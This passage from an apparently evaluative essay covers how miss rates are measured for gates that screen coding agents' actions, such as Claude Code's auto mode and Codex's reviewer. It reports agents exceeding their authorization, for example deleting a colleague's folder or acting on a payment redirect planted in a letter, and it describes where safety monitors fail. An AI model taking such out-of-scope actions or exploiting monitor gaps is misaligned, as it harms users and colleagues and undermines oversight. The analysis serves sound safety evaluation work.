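Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from misread consent. In one, the classifier took "clean up the PR" as approval for a forced push. In the scope study's example, Alex does consent to deleting stale artifacts for certain tickets, but a gate that extends that consent to every artifact for those tickets will let the agent delete Priya's too. In both cases, the gate treats agreement to a goal as agreement to any action that serves it.

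To prevent this, Anthropic already instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. The misses happened anyway. In the scope study, one sentence about owners and environments prevented most misses. The tests were different, but the results suggest that a concrete limit helps a gate more than general advice to be careful about consent.

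An unverified claim of permission can also look verified by the time it reaches the gate. *Silence Is Endorsement* examines systems in which one model proposes an action, another summarizes the conversation and a third decides whether the action is authorized. The summary can keep the claim that someone authorized the action but drop the note that nobody verified it. Even when instructed to reject unverified claims, some deciding models still accepted them, and others began rejecting legitimate requests. The paper recommends storing the source of each permission in a separate field that stays attached to the claim.

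Codex shows that a gate can judge the authorization correctly and approve the action anyway. Its reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and, separately, how much harm the action could do. With the scope statements added, one run gave these results for the 84 out-of-scope actions:

| Reviewer's ratings | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 6 | 0 |
| Low authorization, medium risk | 16 | 14 |
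| Low authorization, high risk | 0 | 46 |
| No authorization rating, high risk | 0 | 2 |

The written justifications for 15 of the 16 medium-risk approvals described the action as reversible, limited or small. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer may approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high and the user has sufficiently authorized it, so an action that could do only a little harm needs little permission.

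That is sensible for fetching a public web page, but less so for Priya's folder. Losing one folder matters little to the company, but Priya may lose a month of work. If the reviewer had blocked every action with a low authorization rating, it would have missed 6 of the 84 actions instead of 22, cutting the miss rate from 26 to 7 per cent. It might also have blocked more authorized actions, depending on how often those receive a low rating.

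### Is it fair to count these as misses?

A gate can hardly enforce a rule that nobody has given it. A new employee who received Alex's request might also delete Priya's folder, and most people would blame the person who wrote the request. On this view, a miss rate of 93 per cent mainly measures how well the gate can match the benchmark's labels without being given the rule behind them.

OpenAI's own tests support part of the objection. Trębacz and colleagues reported that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of invented overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, but in the scope study it blocked 7 per cent. The two tests used different reviewer models, but the difference in the kind of danger probably matters more. A reviewer can often recognize a weakened security setting from the action itself, whereas deleting Priya's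 folder looks the same as deleting Alex's.

Some rules should not need stating. Many people would check before deleting a folder in shared storage that might belong to someone else, and auto mode's standard rules already require the classifier to block changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. Other restrictions in the benchmark were impossible to guess, such as a limit to one software component that the request never mentioned.

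Not knowing a user's rule can also be a reason to ask the user. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, an agent product that asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three more permissive products. A gate that can only allow or block has no good option when the rule is missing. Blocking every unclear action would stop much of the work that users want done.

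The objection also doesn't apply to the 8 to 26 per cent of out-of-scope actions that the gates approved when the request stated the rules. Those misses are the better measure of a gate's judgement. The 54 to 93 per cent reflects the vague request, the agent and the gate together, and all three contribute when the colleague loses a folder.

Benchmarks disagree on what counts as exceeding permission. Qu and colleagues call an unrequested action overeager only if it changes something or reads a sensitive location. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts every call that the task does not need, and gives more weight to calls that are irreversible or affect other people. In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. Checking the account balance counts as excess, although few users would object. A call planted in the letter, which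 uses the same tool as the rent adjustment but redirects another payment to an attacker, also counts as excess and has 27 times the weight of the balance check.

### Who should write the rules?

Letting users write the limits seems natural because they know the task best. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

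One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
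| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, its difference from the first group remained significant, but its difference from the second did not. Participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

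Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories, like labels on a command, did not separate requested actions from unrequested ones. Spending, sending and deleting each included both, so a "never delete" rule would also have stopped a deletion the user wanted. No available rule allowed only the deletions the user had requested. Participants chose "never" most often for private information, the one category in which every action was unrequested. They did not know that in advance, though, and may have chosen it because they cared more about privacy.

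It is less clear why people with their own rules approved so much more. One possible reason is that they risked no real money or data. Yan also recruited some participants for this group alone, so the comparison was not fully random. Some of the extra help may also have been welcome. All 31 people in this group who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it, which arguably made the call authorized.

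The study is therefore stronger evidence against broad categories than against written rules. The rules that worked in the scope study were narrow, and eight statements were enough for all 128 tasks. They covered ownership, environments, components and protected branches, which tend to stay the same from one request to the next. A company's administrators usually know these facts already and could write the rules once for everyone. A real company would need more than eight rules, but far fewer than one per request.

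OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a company can set the reviewer's policy for all its employees, overriding any individual's policy. In Claude Code, administrators can distribute rules that developers can add to but not remove. But according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a developer's own exception can still override one of the company's soft blocks. For a limit that must always hold, Anthropic advises a fixed rule that blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

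Limits that apply to one task have to come from the user. Anthropic's classifier considers instructions such as "don't push until I review", but the harness shortens long conversations to save space and may drop the message containing them. Users who need a limit to last have to put it in the settings.

The agent and the project's files are poor sources of permission. Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. But it passes the project's CLAUDE.md file to the classifier, so a team should review changes to that file as carefully as changes to code.

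Written rules will still have gaps, and a user can fill some of them as they appear. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a denied action. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Because the user has seen the command, their consent isn't stretched as it was in Anthropic's examples. But this works only for actions the gate has blocked. If the gate had allowed the deletion, Alex would never have been asked about Priya's folder.

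## How are misses measured, and what does a miss rate mean?

Published miss rates for gates on agents' actions range from about 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Much of this spread comes from how testers chose the actions, labelled them and counted the results, though some gates are also better than others.

### Choosing the actions

A tester needs dangerous actions to measure misses and acceptable ones to measure false blocks. There are four common kinds of test set:

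| Kind of test set | Example | Who decides what is dangerous | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated commands | 676 harmful and 496 harmless shell commands | The compilers, from a public list of misused programs | The user's request and the state of the machine |
| Recorded incidents | Agent Incident Registry, 487 records | Whoever reported or catalogued the incident | Incidents nobody noticed, and acceptable actions |
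| Synthetic scenario families | Beno's 2,643 tool calls in 106 groups | Two models following a written rulebook | The frequencies and surprises of real work |
| Tasks with executable reference answers | AmPermBench, 128 tasks | A fixed policy that lists the permitted targets | Dangers other than acting on the wrong target |

The 676 harmful commands come from GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse to get around security restrictions. Nine language models classified the commands from their text alone and missed between 2 and 21 per cent of them. The test set excludes four of the list's twelve categories because the danger of those commands depends on the machine, for instance on who may run programs as an administrator. This makes the remaining commands easier to label, but it removes many of the cases in which a gate would need information beyond the command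 itself.

The choice of acceptable actions matters just as much. All nine models accepted at least 96.8 per cent of the harmless commands, but most of those commands were as simple as listing a folder. The result is therefore weak evidence about false blocks in real work, where harmless commands often resemble harmful ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that several detectors raised more false alarms on acceptable runs built to look like attacks than on ordinary acceptable runs.

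A tester can measure misses by replaying actions from incident records, which have the advantage of describing real events. In the Agent Incident Registry, which Beno cites, the agent acted in 336 records, and 81 of those involved actual harm. The registry contains no ordinary work, so it can't be used to measure false blocks.

Synthetic scenarios can supply any number of both kinds of action. But the calls in one family are variations on a single situation, so tuning a gate on some of them in effect tunes it for the rest. Beno therefore assigned each whole family to either development or the final test.

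### Deciding which actions are dangerous

Someone has to label every action, and the labels can be wrong. In the invented example with 100 dangerous and 1,000 acceptable actions, the gate missed 12 dangerous ones. Suppose the labellers had also marked 1 per cent of the acceptable actions, or 10, as dangerous. The gate would correctly allow nearly all of these, and the testers would count them as misses. If it allowed all 10, the measured miss rate would rise from 12 per cent to 20 per cent (22 out of 110). A small rate of labelling errors can raise the miss rate this much because acceptable actions far outnumber dangerous ones.

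After running the models, the compilers found seven GTFOBins commands that were labelled harmful even though no rule in the models' instructions required blocking them. All seven install software packages. Installing a package can run harmful code, but whether it does depends on the package's contents, which the models could not read. None of the nine models blocked the simplest of these commands, `dpkg -i`, so all nine were marked wrong on it.

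People do not always agree on labels. For *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, human annotators rated agents' runs from 0 to 5. Their agreement averaged 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no did not improve agreement.

A reference answer avoids such disagreement because a program can apply it. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, a program marked an action as out of scope if any of its targets was missing from the permitted list. This rule is consistent but not always sensible. Three of the 143 out-of-scope actions changed nothing, because one was a dry run and two tried to restart services that did not exist. Allowing them did no harm but could still count as a miss.

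Ji and colleagues used a language model to label actions against their permitted list. A human checker reviewed a sample of 50 labels and disputed 6. Ji and colleagues report that reversing those 6 would lower the miss rate only from 81.0 to 79.6 per cent. This test is too lenient, because about 30 labels would be in doubt if the disagreement rate in the sample held for all 253 actions. Even so, the miss rate would fall from 81 per cent to a low figure only if the errors were heavily skewed in one direction.

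### Setting the threshold and counting

Testers should fix the threshold before they look at the test results. If they try several and report the best, part of the good result is luck. Beno set the threshold at 0.5 in advance. Choosing the threshold on separate data is also sound, though it may not catch exactly the same share of attacks in the test. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a threshold meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks caught 68 per cent of those in the test.

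Many gates can do more than allow or block, so a miss rate depends on how testers count the other answers. In the GTFOBins test, a model could also answer "warn", which asks the user to confirm. The testers counted a warning on a harmful command as a miss because an attacker at the keyboard would simply confirm. One model, Foundation-Sec-8B, failed to block 145 of the 676 harmful commands, a miss rate of 21 per cent. It warned on 128 of those 145, so if warnings counted as catches, its miss rate would be 2.5 per cent. For a gate on an agent, where the person who confirms is not the attacker, the right figure depends on how carefully that person reads before confirming.

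Missing verdicts cause a similar problem. Some Anthropic models returned no verdict on certain harmful commands because the models' own safety filters were triggered, and the testers scored these as misses. Counting them as blocks would raise the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught from 92.9 to 97.2 per cent. The authorization-scope study counted missing verdicts as blocks because the products it tested do the same. The right convention depends on what the harness does when it receives no verdict.

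Retries can also distort the totals. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services in AmPermBench, the agent often retried one service at a time. Each blocked retry of a permitted restart counted as another false block, though all came from the same disagreement.

### How much of the result is chance?

Anthropic's miss rate of 17 per cent for auto mode rests on 52 dangerous actions, of which the gate must have allowed 9. Another 52 actions of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured rate *p* in a sample of *n*, its two ends are

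```
(p + z²/(2n) ± z × sqrt(p(1 - p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)
```

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the centre is 19.6 per cent and the interval extends 10.2 points either way, so it runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true rate. To narrow this one to about 3 points either way, Anthropic would need some 600 real overeager actions.

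The interval for the 1,000 invented data thefts is much narrower, at 4.4 to 7.3 per cent. It applies only to thefts like the invented ones, because a large sample can still be unrepresentative.

The formula also assumes that the actions are independent, but actions from the same session usually aren't. If a gate is wrong about what the user allowed, it may make the same mistake on several actions in a row. Ji and colleagues accounted for this by bootstrapping, which meant randomly resampling whole tasks from their results, with repeats, 10,000 times and recalculating the miss rate each time. Their interval for the 81 per cent miss rate runs from 73.8 to 87.4 per cent. The Wilson formula gives nearly the same range for these data, but its interval can be far too narrow when a few sessions supply most of the actions.

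A gate's decisions can also vary when it screens the same actions again. The authorization-scope study ran the same 24 out-of-scope actions through Claude Code's gate three times under the original requests. The gate missed 13 (54 per cent) during the live tasks, then 10 (42 per cent) and 16 (67 per cent) when the researchers resubmitted the actions. A developer who had changed the gate's prompt between the first two runs might have reported a 12-point improvement that was only noise. Codex's gate varied much less, missing 77 or 78 of its 84 actions each time.

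The simplest remedy is to repeat the test and publish every count. To compare two versions of a gate, testers should run both on the same actions during the same period and examine the actions that the versions label differently. Otherwise, a change by the provider can be mistaken for a difference between the versions. Anthropic may have averaged repeated runs for its March figures, since no whole number of misses out of 52 gives the 6.6 per cent it reported for the first stage alone.

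### Why most blocks can be wrong

A gate with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the gate has auto mode's March rates of 17 per cent for misses and 0.4 per cent for false blocks. The 10 is invented. On average the gate would do this:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
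| Acceptable | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| Total | 48.3 | 9,951.7 | 10,000 |

Of about 48 blocks, about 8 are right. The share of blocks that are right is the gate's precision. PreAct-Bench calculates it for any base rate *π*, the share of actions that are dangerous:

```
precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 - π) × false-block rate)
```

If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 10, the same gate's precision would rise from 17 to 68 per cent. A test set with many dangerous actions therefore makes a gate's alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector on a set of agent runs in which 87 per cent had failed, and at least 97 per cent of the detector's alarms were correct. At a more realistic failure rate of 5 per cent, its precision would be 25 per cent, and at a failure rate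 of 1 per cent it would be 6 per cent.

Low precision is acceptable if a false block only makes the agent retry once. In that case, 40 false blocks in 10,000 actions are a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of stopping 8 dangerous actions. Low precision becomes a problem when a person reviews each block, because a reviewer who finds five false alarms for every real one may soon stop reading the alerts.

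### Errors that add up

Small error rates add up when a gate checks each action against many rules, as Jev's results with Beno's 23 rules showed. Even if each rule fired wrongly on only 1 per cent of clean actions, independently of the others, the share of clean actions interrupted would be

```
1 - 0.99^23 = 0.206
```

or about 21 per cent.

False alarms tend to cluster, as in Beno's data, so the share of harmless sessions with at least one is lower than it would be if errors were independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested detectors for agents that another party recruits to leak information. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per call, independent errors would have put at least one alarm in 69 per cent of harmless sessions, but the measured share was 59 per cent.

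A model with a lower false-alarm rate per rule can still interrupt more clean actions. With the longer rules in Beno's study, the rate per rule was 0.23 per cent for Liquid d1-ultra and 0.83 per cent for Jev 1.14, but Liquid d1-ultra interrupted 15 of the 252 clean actions and Jev 1.14 interrupted 12. The difference of three actions could be chance. Still, a developer who cares about interruptions should count interrupted actions directly.

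Misses add up over a session in the same way. Ray gives the formula for independent steps. If a share *q* of actions is dangerous and the gate misses a share *m* of those, the chance of at least one miss in *H* steps is

```
1 - (1 - q × m)^H
```

If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the gate misses 17 per cent of those, and a session has 200 actions, the chance that a session contains a dangerous action that the gate allowed is 3.3 per cent. A team that runs 1,000 such sessions a week should expect around 33 affected sessions. If dangerous actions cluster in a few sessions, fewer sessions will be affected, but each will contain more misses.

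### How one product got miss rates of 17 and 81 per cent

Both figures describe Claude Code's auto mode in the spring of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the classifier's model in Anthropic's test and the agent in the test by Ji and colleagues. The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the gap between the figures.

| | 17 per cent | 81 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 52, from employees' real sessions | 142, from 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks |
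| Why they count as dangerous | An employee refused the action, or a later review flagged it | The action affected a target that the policy did not permit |
| Project edits that skip the classifier | Not part of the measure | Counted as misses |
| 95% interval | 9–30% | 74–87% |

The third row accounts for part of the difference, since the miss rate falls to 70 per cent without those edits. Both rates are useful, because the 81 per cent describes what happens to a user in these tasks and the 70 per cent describes how well the classifier judges what it receives.

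The rest of the gap comes mainly from the kind of action tested. A single gate could produce both results. Suppose, using invented figures, that it misses 10 per cent of plainly excessive actions and 70 per cent of those that are wrong only because of an unstated detail, such as who owns a job. If 12 per cent of the dangerous actions in ordinary work are of the second kind, the overall miss rate is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 70, or about 17 per cent. In a test made up entirely of the second kind, it is 70 per cent. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the different workload and say that the two rates are not directly comparable.

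The authorization-scope study used the same 128 tasks with newer models and found a miss rate of 54 per cent for Claude Code, or 13 misses among the 24 out-of-scope actions that reached the gate. That sample is too small to show an improvement since the spring, because the interval around the new rate is 35 to 72 per cent, which includes the earlier 70 per cent.

### Counting misses in live use

A false block is easy to notice because the agent or the user encounters it, but a miss triggers no alert and the session continues. Someone may later discover that a branch or folder is missing, but may never learn that a password was copied.

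This also affects Anthropic's 52 actions, because the sample leaves out dangerous actions that neither an employee nor a later review noticed. If there were 20 such actions and the gate missed half of them, the miss rate would be 19 out of 72, or 26 per cent, instead of 17 per cent. The unnoticed actions were probably harder to recognize than the others, so 17 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

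Random audits can find some of the missing cases. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a scheme for training AI systems in which a judge checks every answer that an auditor has flagged and a random share of the rest, so the auditor can't hide errors by flagging nothing. The same scheme works for a gate if the reviewers correct for the unequal sampling. Suppose they confirm that 340 blocks were right, then check a random 5 per cent of the allowed actions and find 3 misses. Each miss represents 20, so the estimate is 60 misses among 400 dangerous actions, or 15 per cent. With only three misses in the sample, the true total could plausibly be between 12 and 175, and the miss rate between 3 and 34 per cent.

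Random audits need large samples to find rare misses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of items fail. In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, fewer than 2 in 10,000 allowed actions are misses, so reviewers would have to check about 27,000 allowed actions for the same chance of finding a miss.

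Auditors can estimate the miss rate more precisely by checking some kinds of action more often, such as deletions or commands that scored just below the threshold, and then giving findings from those groups proportionally less weight. A small first audit helps them decide where to look. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes one for labels that a language model had given to LinkedIn records. Readers who did not know the model's labels checked 350 records and found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Because misses were the larger problem, the second round checked records that the model had not flagged.

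An audit's accuracy depends on the people who carry it out. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused only 14 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. Auditors have more time and know what they are looking for, but if they recognize only half of the misses, the estimate will be half of what it should be. They also need facts that the command doesn't show, such as who owned a deleted folder.

Planted tests avoid both problems because it is known in advance which actions are dangerous. In the study with paid testers, the gate missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 11 per cent. Treating the commands as independent gives an interval of 9 to 13 per cent. If many testers received the same command, though, there were far fewer than 1,053 separate tests, and the interval should be wider. Planted tests also measure only the dangers that somebody thought to plant.

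If developers have already studied the test cases, a low miss rate may only mean that they fixed the gate's mistakes on those cases. A held-out set, like the one in Apollo Research's exercise with auto mode, guards against this. But the published fall in that exercise's miss rate, from 12 to 7 per cent, also includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the gate. A separate figure for the held-out attacks would be more informative. A held-out set also gives weaker evidence when it is reused. Beno reused the sealed test calls in later experiments, after the first results were known, and describes those experiments as exploratory.

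A test on stored actions can't show what an agent does after a block. Ray ran 389 tasks containing planted attacks, both with and without a gate. One gate, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when the gate was on. Ray takes those 22 attacks as evidence that blocking changes what the agent proposes next, though agents' behaviour can also vary from run to run. A miss rate for single actions therefore poorly predicts how many sessions end in harm. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan likewise found only a weak link between a guard's judgement of single actions and the safety of whole tasks.

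### Comparing gates at more than one threshold

A gate's miss rate depends on its threshold, so a fuller way to compare gates is to calculate the miss rate and the false-block rate at every threshold and plot them as a curve, usually called the ROC curve. If one gate has a lower miss rate at every false-block rate, it is the better gate. Often the curves cross, and then the choice depends on how many false blocks users will accept.

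Many papers reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it (AUROC or AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had an AUC of 0.88, but with 2 per cent of runs under attack and a threshold chosen to catch 80 per cent of attacks, it raised 12 false alarms for every correct one. Ray found that a model with an AUC of 0.81 blocked 78 per cent of acceptable items when its threshold was set to keep misses below 10 per cent.

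Youden's J summarizes a single threshold. It equals recall minus the false-block rate, so a perfect gate scores 1 and a gate whose decisions have nothing to do with danger scores 0. The table applies it to the three thresholds in the invented example from the beginning, again with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Youden's J | Misses in 10,000 actions | False blocks in 10,000 actions |
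|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.4 | 899 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2% | 0.86 | 1.2 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.3% | 0.65 | 3.5 | 30 |

J is slightly higher at a threshold of 0.2 than at 0.5. But moving from 0.5 to 0.2 avoids 0.8 misses and adds 699 false blocks, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 870 times as bad as a false block. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of either error, however rare dangerous actions are. It is therefore useful for comparing how well models separate dangerous actions from safe ones, but unsuitable for choosing a threshold.

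For most developers, the miss rate at a fixed false-block rate is easier to use. They decide how many false blocks users will tolerate, set every gate to that level and compare the misses. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* compared Jev this way with a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity. When set to flag no more harmless calls than the probe, Jev caught far fewer leaks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that setting the threshold this way also takes only examples of acceptable behavior, which any team has in plenty.

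The developer should choose which false-alarm rate to hold fixed based on what an alarm does. If an alarm stops one call, this should be the false-block rate per call. If it halts the whole agent, it should be the share of harmless sessions that are halted.

All of these measures treat a deleted scratch file the same as a deleted production database. Weighting each failure by its severity would correct this. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for robots and reports the share of the total weight that the classifier catches. Suppose that, of 100 dangerous actions, 90 are minor with a weight of 1 each and 10 are severe with a weight of 50 each, for a total of 590. A gate that misses 12 minor actions has a miss rate of 12 per cent and lets through 2 per cent of the total weight. A gate that misses 9 minor actions and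 3 severe ones has the same miss rate but lets through 27 per cent of the weight. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the unweighted counts should be reported too. The paper also reports recall for severe failures alone, which only requires deciding which failures count as severe.

An overall rate can also hide a category in which the gate misses many harmful actions. On the GTFOBins commands, the nine models caught every reverse shell (a connection that gives an attacker remote control) but on average only 57 per cent of the commands that use a legitimate program to run something else. Those commands made up 5 per cent of the harmful ones, so they barely affected the overall rate. Weighting the categories equally lowered two models' scores by more than 5 points.

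Miss rates for small categories need their own confidence intervals. That second group has only 34 commands, and 7 of them are the package installations with doubtful labels. In AmPermBench, auto mode missed three of the four dangerous service restarts, a miss rate of 75 per cent with a confidence interval of 30 to 95 per cent.

### What a miss-rate report must state

Ray and the authorization-scope study both end with recommendations for reporting. Together with the problems above, they suggest this list:

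- where the actions came from, and how many were dangerous and how many acceptable
- who labelled them, by what rule, and how often the labellers disagreed
- what the gate received, and whether the user's request stated the limits that the labels enforce
- the version of the gate, its threshold and when the testers chose it
- how the testers counted warnings, missing verdicts, retries and actions that the gate never screened
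- the false-block rate at the same threshold, per action and per session
- an interval for each rate, and the results of repeated runs
- misses by category and by severity
- whether the gate's developers had access to the test actions
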